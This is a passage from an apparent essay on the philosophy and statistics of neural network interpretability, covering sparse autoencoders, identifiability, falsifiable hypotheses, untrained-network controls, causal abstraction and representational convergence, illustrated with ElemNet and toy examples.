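The rival algorithms are harder to dismiss. Suppose a plant flowers when exactly one of two genes is active, and a network has learned to predict flowering. The first XOR formula contains a step that detects when both genes are active, so a biologist might look for a protein that does this, but the second formula has no such step. If the network passed the tests for both formulas, as Méloux and colleagues' network did for their two algorithms, it would give her no reason to expect that protein to exist.

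Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these lists are unique and complete, and whether their features can be broken down further.

They give a simple example of why the number of features matters. Suppose a network's activations encode three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate both "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only "blue square". Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine features, even though the six are more basic.

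Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, so its set of features was incomplete. For instance, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had no similar feature. Other features from the larger autoencoder repeated or combined features the smaller one already had.

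The team trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to test whether large autoencoders' features were basic. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features. It seems safer to call many features partly composite than to reduce them entirely to their parts.

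An autoencoder trained on a materials network could raise the same difficulty. A small one might have separate features for alkali metals and halogens, and a larger one might have a feature for alkali halides, such as table salt. Whether the network seemed to contain the category "alkali halide" would then depend on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

### Many mechanisms behind the same data

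People who agree on a network and on how to describe it could still disagree about which facts about the world produced it. Training uses only the data, so if two possible worlds would generate the same data, the same training run would produce the same network in both. We could not then tell which world the network came from by inspecting it.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A *disentangled representation* separates the factors that produced the data, such as an object's size and position, so that changing one factor changes only one part of the representation. In *unsupervised* learning, the aim is to find these factors without labels.

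A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose two independent factors, z_1 and z_2, produce the data, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two others:

u_1 = (z_1 + z_2) / √2

u_2 = (z_1 − z_2) / √2

The variables u_1 and u_2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve as z_1 and z_2, so a world with u_1 and u_2 as its basic factors could produce exactly the same data. A hidden unit that tracks z_1 perfectly would be disentangled if the basic factors were z_1 and z_2, but a mixture of both factors if they were u_1 and u_2.

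The theorem shows that this also holds for distributions other than bell curves. If two or more independent factors have a distribution smooth enough to have a density, they can be replaced in infinitely many ways by new factors that each depend on all the old ones, without changing the data. So no unsupervised method can guarantee finding the right factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

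Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images with known factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team found no way to pick out the good models without using the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so which models count as good depends partly on the measure.

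Finding the right factors may still be possible. The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. With the right extra information, the factors can become *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine them up to harmless changes in, for example, their order or scale.

One source of extra information is an *auxiliary variable*, something recorded with the data that affects how the factors vary. Suppose it is the season. In summer, z_1 and z_2 both have variance 1, but in winter the variance of z_2 rises to 4. The covariance of u_1 and u_2 in winter is then:

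(1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5

Independent factors have zero covariance, so u_1 and u_2 are no longer independent. If we assume that the true factors are independent within each season, we can rule out u_1 and u_2. If the data are also linear mixtures of the factors, only z_1 and z_2 remain, up to order, sign and scale. Identifying the factors from nonlinear mixtures requires more variation between conditions and stronger assumptions about the distributions.

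Data from several environments can help in the same way, or by showing which relationships hold in all of them. D'Amour and colleagues mention this as a remedy for problems like the ink markings. In a clinic where nobody draws on patients' skin, ink would stop predicting cancer, while a lesion's appearance should still predict it.

Interventions can also make factors identifiable, but they have to be experiments on the target system rather than changes to a network's activations. If an experimenter changes z_1 and leaves z_2 alone, both u factors change. Someone who believed in the u factors could still say that the experiment had changed both of them at once. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a reason to think that she changed only one factor.

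All these remedies depend on something people know or assume about the target, such as that the factors are independent within a season. Even when z_1 is identifiable, someone still has to work out whether it measures size, temperature, or something else.

### Claims that survive the rivals

Many scientists would say that underdetermination is normal and usually harmless. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that a dropped ball speeds up, because both versions imply that it does.

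This reply is right about any claim that all the rivals share. It also suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether a claim stays true across all the networks, descriptions and mechanisms that fit the evidence equally well. Most claims about the café fail it:

| Claim | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An extra coffee adds 3 dollars to the bill. | Yes | Every accurate network and every possible pricing rule agrees. |
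| One hidden unit counts the drinks. | No | The network with units for coffees and teas is just as accurate. |
| The number of drinks is recoverable from the hidden layer. | No | A network could have just one hidden unit, 3a + 2b, which is 6 for two coffees and also for three teas. |
| The café starts from a base price of 2.50 dollars. | No | Separate prices for coffee and tea give the same bills. |

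Nobody can check every rival interpretation of a real network, so researchers have to sample them. They can retrain the network with different seeds and designs, and describe it with autoencoders of several sizes. In Nielsen and colleagues' image classifiers, trucks were consistently next to cars, but their other neighbour changed from run to run. This check therefore supports the claim that trucks resemble cars, but not the claim that trucks resemble ships more than horses.

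For changes made by an invertible matrix, algebra can replace the sampling. If a weighted sum of the activations h gives some quantity, c · h, then the mixed activations give the same quantity with different weights:

c · h = (c A⁻¹) · (A h)

So we can say that the quantity is recoverable from this layer, but not that a particular unit stands for it. We can't rely on distances between activations either, because A can stretch some directions more than others. If sodium and potassium had identical activations, no choice of A could separate them, but A could move two elements with merely similar activations far apart.

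A claim that fails the test may still be true. The café may really have a base price, which the owner could confirm. False claims can also pass, because the sampled rivals may all have the same fault. "Ink is a sign of cancer" would pass however many times the network was retrained on the same photographs.

Claims about the network's whole function, such as the price of an extra coffee, pass most easily. A claim about a hidden pattern needs much more testing. Suppose the chemist with the unfamiliar family of elements retrains ElemNet twenty times, tries other designs and several sizes of autoencoder, and finds the same family every time, but never in untrained networks. This would be good evidence that the family reflects a regularity in the database. But the enthalpies in the database come from density functional theory, so the regularity could be an error that the theory makes for those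 elements. More networks trained on the same enthalpies would repeat the error, whereas laboratory measurements of some of the compounds could expose it.

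## Interpretations that no result could refute

Duede also complains that a world-directed interpretation can be *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no result anyone could obtain would count against it. An underdetermined interpretation, by contrast, has rivals that fit equally well, but it can still rule out many results. For example, nobody can tell from the bills whether the café starts from a base price of 2.50 dollars or has separate prices for coffee and tea, but a bill of 9 dollars for two coffees and a tea would refute both accounts. No bill or arrangement of hidden units would refute the claim that the network "has captured the logic of the café's pricing".

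A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A claim that fits every possible result equally well therefore gets no support from any of them, though it can seem well supported because nothing ever goes against it.

### The case for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on unchecked intuition and too little on hypotheses that could be proved wrong. They were especially wary of pictures, because a vivid picture of what a neuron responds to can make people feel they understand it, whether or not the picture is accurate. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly to television static, a method that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square instead.

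They also show how to improve a hypothesis in stages, starting from one that nobody could test:

| Strength | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons that respond selectively to a feature are the foundation of how networks work. | Nothing, because "foundation" is too vague. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. | Finding none, though a few might turn up by chance. |
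| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower accuracy. | Accuracy stays the same. |
| Strong | Deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across many neurons, deleting a curve direction should do more damage. | The damage doesn't follow selectivity, or deleting the direction does no more damage than deleting single neurons. |

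Some claims of the stronger sort have failed. In a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews, researchers in 2017 found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When another team deleted this "sentiment neuron", the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty for neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. They found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it could improve performance.

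Interpretability methods have improved since 2020, particularly those that intervene on a network. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses behind these methods as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It asks for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure.

### Labels chosen afterwards

A label that someone writes after looking at a feature's strongest examples will nearly always fit them, so it is more useful to check which other examples the label rules out.

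In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, then used another language model to label the features. One feature responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which rules out very little.

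A feature that responded to the word "small" had a better label, roughly "adjectives describing size", because this label could be tested. If the label were right, the feature would also respond to "large" and "tiny". One of the example passages contains "large", and the feature wasn't active there, so the label was wrong.

Suppose a feature in a materials network is active for lithium fluoride, sodium chloride and potassium bromide. The labels "alkali halides" and "compounds whose charges cancel" both fit. A chemist can write down both labels and then check whether the feature is active for magnesium oxide, whose charges cancel but which isn't an alkali halide. If she chooses a label after seeing that result, she can't use the result to test it.

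### Failures explained away

Suppose the chemist labels the feature "alkali halides", but it doesn't activate for rubidium iodide, which is an alkali halide. She could say that the network spreads the concept over many units and that this feature is only part of it. Or she could say that the network has a similar concept that is too complex for humans to grasp. Either might be true, but if she is willing to say this about any compound that doesn't fit, no result could refute her label.

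To make "it's distributed" refutable, as the strong hypothesis in the table does, the researcher has to name a direction in the layer and predict how much damage deleting it will do. "It's too complex for humans" can also be tested, though less easily. If the feature tracks something real that chemists have no word for, adding its value to a model that already includes every known property should improve predictions for new compounds. If predictions don't improve, there is much less reason to believe the unnamed concept exists.

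When deleting part of a network has no effect, a researcher can fairly suggest that the rest of the network compensated. If so, deleting the suspected backup as well should change the output. A researcher who explains every failed prediction by compensation, but never looks for the backup, is no longer testing the interpretation.

### Mappings that fit anything

A three-letter coded message can mean "tin" or "gas" if the reader can choose the key after seeing the message, so the meaning comes from the key. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that one of the main ways of testing mechanisms in neural networks has this problem.

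The method, *causal abstraction*, tests a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states between inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. Because the algorithm's steps rarely sit in single units, researchers look for an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into new variables φ(h). They assign some of these variables to a step of the algorithm and then test the assignment:

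1. Run the network on two inputs and calculate φ(h) for each.
2. Replace the variables for that step in one input with those from the other.
3. Turn the result back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the rest of the network run.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers train φ to increase this accuracy, then measure it on new pairs of inputs.

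Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task gets a perfect score on any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every layer can produce every output. It also assumes that the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

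The proof works because every input produces distinct activations. A flexible enough φ can therefore encode which inputs went into a swap. φ⁻¹ can then send each swapped combination to activations that happen to give the required answer, so the map contains the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

The proof only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether researchers could find one in practice. In one task, a language model is given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to complete it with the right name. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then chooses one. With a flexible map, this algorithm got near-perfect scores on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In another task, judging whether pairs of things were equal, the most flexible map scored over 80%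 on a small untrained network.

A flexible φ can find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Restricting φ to linear functions makes the test harder to pass. On a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores followed the model's progress on the task. But some features may not be stored linearly, so a linear map could miss an algorithm that the network does implement.

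Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves. It also helps to test a map on different kinds of cases from those it was trained on. The flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. For ElemNet, this would mean fitting the map on compounds of some elements and testing it on compounds of others. It seems sensible to use both restrictions, and to choose them before seeing any results.

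### Controls on untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing about its target. If a method finds the same pattern there, the pattern isn't evidence of learning.

In an early study of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods for making saliency maps. According to Leavitt and Morcos, many of the methods gave nearly identical maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones or trained the network on shuffled labels. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. The maps still looked sensible because people find edges meaningful.

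A related problem is that a powerful probe can learn the answers itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks*, in which the right answers have nothing to do with what the network has learned. For ElemNet, a researcher could sort the elements into random "families" of the same sizes as the real ones and train the same probe to predict them. If the probe scored 95% on the real families and 90% on the random ones, most of its success would come from memorising each element's family.

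Heap and colleagues did something similar for sparse autoencoders. They compared four versions of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before training, and two with new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. A fifth version, which was meant to fail, was the trained model with each word's input replaced by fresh random numbers every time the word appeared.

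For each autoencoder, the researchers picked 100 features at random and had a language model write a label for each. They then showed the same model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the marked words matched the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped. The control version, which was designed to fail, scored near chance.

Features in the untrained models tended to respond to a single word, such as "papers", while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. The score didn't reflect this difference, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that the trained models had learned nothing. It was also smaller in the smaller models. An earlier study of chess networks found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from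 trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that a feature was learned.

The inputs explain part of this result, and they would matter for ElemNet too. Sodium chloride and sodium bromide share half their input, so even an untrained first layer would give them similar activations. But the inputs for pure elements don't overlap, so an untrained layer wouldn't systematically place sodium closer to potassium than to gold. If the layer did this only after training, that would be evidence of learning.

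### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places in the brain that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, given random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several were "significant" at the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction wouldn't remove that result.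 The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of it.

The paper therefore proposes comparing a result with the results from many untrained networks, instead of with random guessing. If there are B untrained networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 out of 100 untrained networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 untrained networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

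Some familiar findings look weaker when tested this way. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 untrained versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained versions.

In a third test, researchers checked whether a language model's activations predict the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the model's trained input word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The input vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last few layers the difference was statistically clear. So the model's layers do learn something about geography, but much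 of what a probe finds is already in the input vectors.

If a result fails this test, so does the claim that training the layer produced the pattern, but the result itself may still be true. Cities have latitudes regardless of what a probe finds, and a part of speech can be real and useful even if a random layer preserves it.

### The arithmetic of searching

Large searches make chance matches much more common. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a materials network and gets 10,000 features. She compares each with 400 known properties of compounds, such as hardness or melting point:

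10,000 × 400 = 4,000,000 comparisons

If no feature were related to any property, a threshold of 0.001 would still give about 4,000 matches. About a third of the features would have at least one match, assuming the comparisons were independent. The researcher could write a whole paper using only the most striking matches.

One remedy is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 1 in 80 million. Another is to check the 4,000 matches on new compounds. Only about four should pass by chance at the threshold that produced the original matches.

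Neither remedy deals with correlations that are real but trivial. A correlation of 0.012 would pass even the stricter threshold if ElemNet's database held the same number of compounds and they were all independent, yet it would account for less than 0.02% of the variation. Comparing the trained network with untrained ones helps, but the researcher can't test each match separately, because reaching a p-value of 1 in 80 million would take about 80 million untrained networks. A better test would repeat the whole search on, say, 100 untrained networks and record the strongest match in each. If the trained network's strongest match is stronger than nearly all of these, the size of the search can't explain it.

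### Rewriting a vague claim

Jha and colleagues suggested that ElemNet's later layers capture "interactions between elements". That claim is nearly unfalsifiable, since the same could be said of any network that combines its inputs. In their plot of layer 2, however, compounds seemed to group by charge balance, which suggests a more definite interpretation.

"Layer 2 encodes a compound's charge" would be definite but too easy. If x_e is an element's share of the compound and q_e is the charge its atoms normally take, the average charge per atom is:

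charge = Σ q_e x_e

For lithium oxide, the average oxidation state is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2) = 0. A probe could calculate it from ElemNet's inputs, so finding it in layer 2 would show nothing about what the network had learned.

The size of the imbalance, |charge|, is a better choice because no weighted sum of the inputs gives it. It is 0 for lithium oxide and about 0.71 for KF₆, one of the unlikely compounds that ElemNet proposed. Each element's charge also needs to be fixed in advance. Iron can take a charge of +2 or +3, so someone free to choose between them could make both FeO and Fe₂O₃ balance. So the test should use only elements that nearly always take the same charge.

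| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | A direction in layer 2 tracks how far a compound is from charge balance, and ElemNet uses it to predict enthalpy. |
| Null hypothesis | Training makes the imbalance no easier to recover, and this direction affects the output no more than a random one. |
| Prediction | On new compounds, a linear probe does better than on at least 96 of 100 untrained networks. Pushing activations towards greater imbalance raises the predicted enthalpy by more than an equal push in at least 96 of 100 random directions. |
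| Refuting result | Five or more untrained networks match the probe's score, or five or more random directions have as large an effect. |

The cut-off comes from the formula above, since four matches out of 100 give a p-value of 5/101, just under 0.05. If the prediction fails, the researcher can still look for charge balance in layer 3 or try a nonlinear probe, but either would be a new hypothesis that needs testing on new compounds.

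If the prediction succeeds, the researcher has good evidence that the pattern depends on training and that the network uses it. But training can teach a network things that are true only of its data. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink would pass the same kind of test, because an untrained network wouldn't treat ink as a sign of cancer. The researcher could also train a copy of ElemNet on shuffled enthalpies. If the pattern appeared in that copy too, it couldn't come from a link between composition and enthalpy. Neither check would reveal an error in the calculated enthalpies.

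## Independent grounds for a representational claim

An *independent ground* is a reason for a claim about what a pattern in a network represents. It must not presuppose that the network is a fine-grained model of its target (Duede's requirement), and it must not reuse the data or choices that led to the interpretation.

The second condition matters because a researcher can meet the first and still argue in a circle. Suppose the chemist found her unfamiliar family of elements by looking at the 40 compounds for which a pattern in ElemNet's fifth layer was strongest, and she now cites those compounds' unusual formation enthalpies as evidence for the family. She meets the first condition because she has assumed nothing about what the layers store. But her evidence isn't independent, because ElemNet learned the pattern from those enthalpies and she used the pattern to choose the compounds. She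 would probably find something unusual about them even if the family weren't real.

A laboratory test would meet both conditions. She would list the family's members and predict how the enthalpy of certain compounds changes when one member replaces another. A laboratory would then measure the enthalpy of compounds that aren't in the database. The results wouldn't depend on ElemNet, on her choice of examples or on density functional theory (DFT), the method behind the database.

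Many checks are only partly independent. If she calculated the new enthalpies with DFT, she could rule out an accident in the original 40 compounds, but not an error that DFT makes for all the family's elements. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which discusses AI systems that run whole research projects, states that "Independence is not binary" and warns of a loop where the system that came up with an idea also picks the test for it, reads the data and decides whether the idea was right. A person with a favourite pattern can get into the same loop.

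### Four kinds of ground

| Ground | Steps it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee from the network's architecture or training | Detection, and content if its assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions are true of the target |
| An intervention inside the network | Use, and to some extent content | Whether the target has the feature |
| Prior knowledge of the target | Truth, and sometimes explanation | Whether the network's pattern has anything to do with the feature |
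| A new observation or experiment on the target | Truth, and explanation if the experiment changes the feature | Whether the network's pattern stands for the feature |

Some networks for crystals are designed to produce the same internal numbers however the crystal is rotated. Nobody needs a probe to detect this property, but it can't be a discovery either, because the designers built it in knowing that a crystal's energy doesn't depend on its orientation.

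A guarantee based on how the network was trained could be more informative. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which learned representations recover the structure underlying the data. Like the identifiability theorems, this kind of result applies only when its conditions hold, and those are hardest to check in an unfamiliar system.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that researchers should rely more on training. In their view, interpretability research is about the model rather than the world, and networks trained only to predict often fail to learn real mechanisms, so there may be nothing to extract afterwards. They propose *mechanistic world models*, built from reusable parts that each pair entities with a rule for how they change. For the taxi company, the entities would be miles, minutes and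 the fare, and the rule would be the tariff.

This would make the content step easier, because a designer would know where to look for a mechanism and what form it takes, but the mechanism could still be wrong. For example, a part reserved for the effects of asthma would still learn from the hospitals' records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Interventions can test a label that someone assigned by looking at examples. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on layers of two language models. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for labelling the features and 20% for testing the labels, so they never tested a label on the examples that suggested it. They labelled each feature with the next token (a word or part of one) whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active.

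The team then removed each feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the labelled word (ΔL_C) and everything else (ΔL_other):

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

They counted a label as supported if the model got worse on the labelled word and S was above 1.96. Only 45% of the strongly associated features passed, compared with 0.5% of comparison features that were active about as often. So a strong association is a real clue to what a feature does, but in these models it was a little worse than a coin toss. (The test may have missed some correct labels.)

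Chemists used prior knowledge to support a representational claim about ElemNet's first layer. Such knowledge supports the truth step directly, and what chemists know about electrons can also support explanation. But this knowledge is true independently of ElemNet.

Only new observations and experiments can establish a feature nobody knew about, and experiments provide better support for explanations. In a standard philosophical example cited by Posner and colleagues, anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow or the shadow from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Measuring more flagpoles wouldn't reveal this, but experimenting on one would. Shortening the pole would shrink its shadow, whereas shading the ground to remove the shadow wouldn't change the pole's height.

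Even a perfect experiment on the target doesn't settle what the network's pattern represents. A laboratory could confirm the chemist's family of elements even if the pattern in layer 5 tracked something else that happened to resemble it. If she only wants to know about the elements, this hardly matters, because she can publish the family without making any claim about the network. She needs evidence from inside the network only if she also wants to claim that ElemNet represented the family, or to trust the next pattern she finds in the same way.

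### Principles for evidence inside the network

Hu and colleagues offer a more detailed guide to what evidence from inside a network can establish. They draw it from neuroscience, where researchers have argued for decades about what a responsive cell or an active region shows. They number the principle about measurement zero because it applies to all the others.

| Principle | Applied to the family in layer 5 |
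|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how the researcher measured. | Look for the family with another method, such as an autoencoder of a different size. |
| 1. Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. | Ask whether a single unit, a direction or the whole layer carries the family. |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that the network uses. | Remove the information about the family and see whether the predicted enthalpies get worse. |
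| 3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. | Find an intervention whose effect would differ if the pattern tracked typical enthalpy instead. |
| 4. Separate what each part does from how the parts work together. | Find out which later layers depend on the pattern. |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice in principle 1. | Retrain the network and see whether the same units, or only the same grouping, return. |

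Cases from neuroscience show why the later principles are needed. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain badly disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after researchers permanently destroy the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect overstates the silenced region's role in singing. Deleting part of a neural network can mislead in a similar way, because the measured effect includes how all the later layers react.

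Sometimes no single intervention is enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, cells on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Researchers silenced one side for a moment, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in the time available. Together, the two experiments suggested that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could have led them to conclude that it recovered by itself.

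A researcher who satisfied all six principles would have good evidence for a mechanism inside the network. Hu and colleagues conclude that the researcher would still need evidence from outside interpretability to establish what the mechanism shows about the world. They suggest behavioural experiments, new datasets, interventions on the target and measurements from the relevant science, where possible without using the model.

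This conclusion seems right, and it fits Duede's argument, though Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about what the inside of a network can contribute. A precise mechanism yields precise predictions, which are easier to refute. But a scientist doesn't always have to apply the principles in full. If measuring a few compounds costs less than a month of interpretability work, the chemist should measure them. The principles are more useful when an experiment is expensive and she has fifty candidate patterns.

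### How much each piece of evidence adds

An invented calculation shows how the grounds combine. Suppose that the chemist gives the family a 10% chance of being real before she looks at the network. If it is real, there is an 80% chance that it shows up in the layer. She has searched through many layers and groupings, so there is also a 60% chance that it would show up if it weren't real. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the family is real once she has found the pattern:

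(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 0.13

Finding the pattern has barely changed anything. Now suppose that she uses untrained networks, new compounds and a limit on how many groupings she tries, and that these controls cut the 60% to 5%:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

Now suppose the laboratory measurements have an 80% chance of matching her prediction if the family is real and an 8% chance if it isn't. The *likelihood ratio* is 80/8, or 10, so a match multiplies the odds that the family is real by 10. They rise from 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8, to about 18, which is a probability of about 0.95.

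If she had gone to the laboratory without running the controls, the same success would have taken her from 0.13 to only 0.60. So controls on the network are worth running, even though she learns nothing new about compounds from them.

The 5% is optimistic, though, because controls on networks can't detect errors in the DFT enthalpies. If those errors alone would produce a false family 20% of the time, her probability after seeing the pattern is 0.31. The laboratory result would then raise it to about 0.82.

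Multiplying the odds also assumes that whatever might have produced a false pattern wouldn't also make the second test succeed. If she replaced the laboratory measurements with DFT calculations, an error in DFT could do both, so the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1 and the second test would add little evidence.

### Agreement between networks

When separately trained networks arrive at similar internal patterns, those patterns may come from the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of this idea, proposes that networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of one world.

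"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different networks to converge. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and larger ones perhaps favour them more strongly.

They also proved a version for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such network gives two observations a and b vectors whose product is:

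f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If b is three times as likely near a as it is in general, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. In this world, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a network trained on either should learn the same similarities.

The networks would therefore share a record of which things occur together. Two networks trained on the pneumonia records could learn exactly the same association between asthma and survival, but the proof would give no reason to think that asthma protects anyone.

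Huh and colleagues tested real networks by taking a picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counting how many were the same. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, the numbers used in a later re-analysis, a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours match on average. Chance would give about 0.1 matching neighbours, so the networks agree far more than unrelated ones would, but they still disagree about most neighbours.

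Huh and colleagues acknowledge this gap and another limit that matters more for science. Their argument covers systems that must perform many tasks. A system with one narrow purpose, such as ElemNet, which predicts a single quantity, could do well with shortcuts, or even with representations that have little to do with reality.

Scientific models show some convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last hidden layers of 59 models. Some take the positions of atoms, others take proteins or molecules written as strings of letters, and a few are general language models. The better a materials model was at predicting energies, the more its last layer resembled that of the best one. Models that take molecules as strings also resembled some of those that take atomic positions, and did so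 more closely than vision models resemble language models.

Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign of a common representation of physical reality. But part of the trend may only reflect the shared task of predicting energy. Each model's energy prediction is computed from its last hidden layer, so the last layers of accurate models must contain similar information about energy. This would produce some increase in similarity even if nothing else converged.

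### Correcting the similarity scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity exaggerate convergence in two ways. The first comes from layer width. If two unrelated layers have 1,000 units each and are compared on 1,001 examples, the expected squared correlation between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is only 1/1,000. But there are a million such pairs, so the expected total is 1,000 instead of zero. Networks can therefore look more similar just because they are wider.

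Deeper networks have more chances to produce a good match, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score s:

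calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 to 0.14. When it was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. For linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of examples, the correlation between a model pair's score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models matched more closely in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

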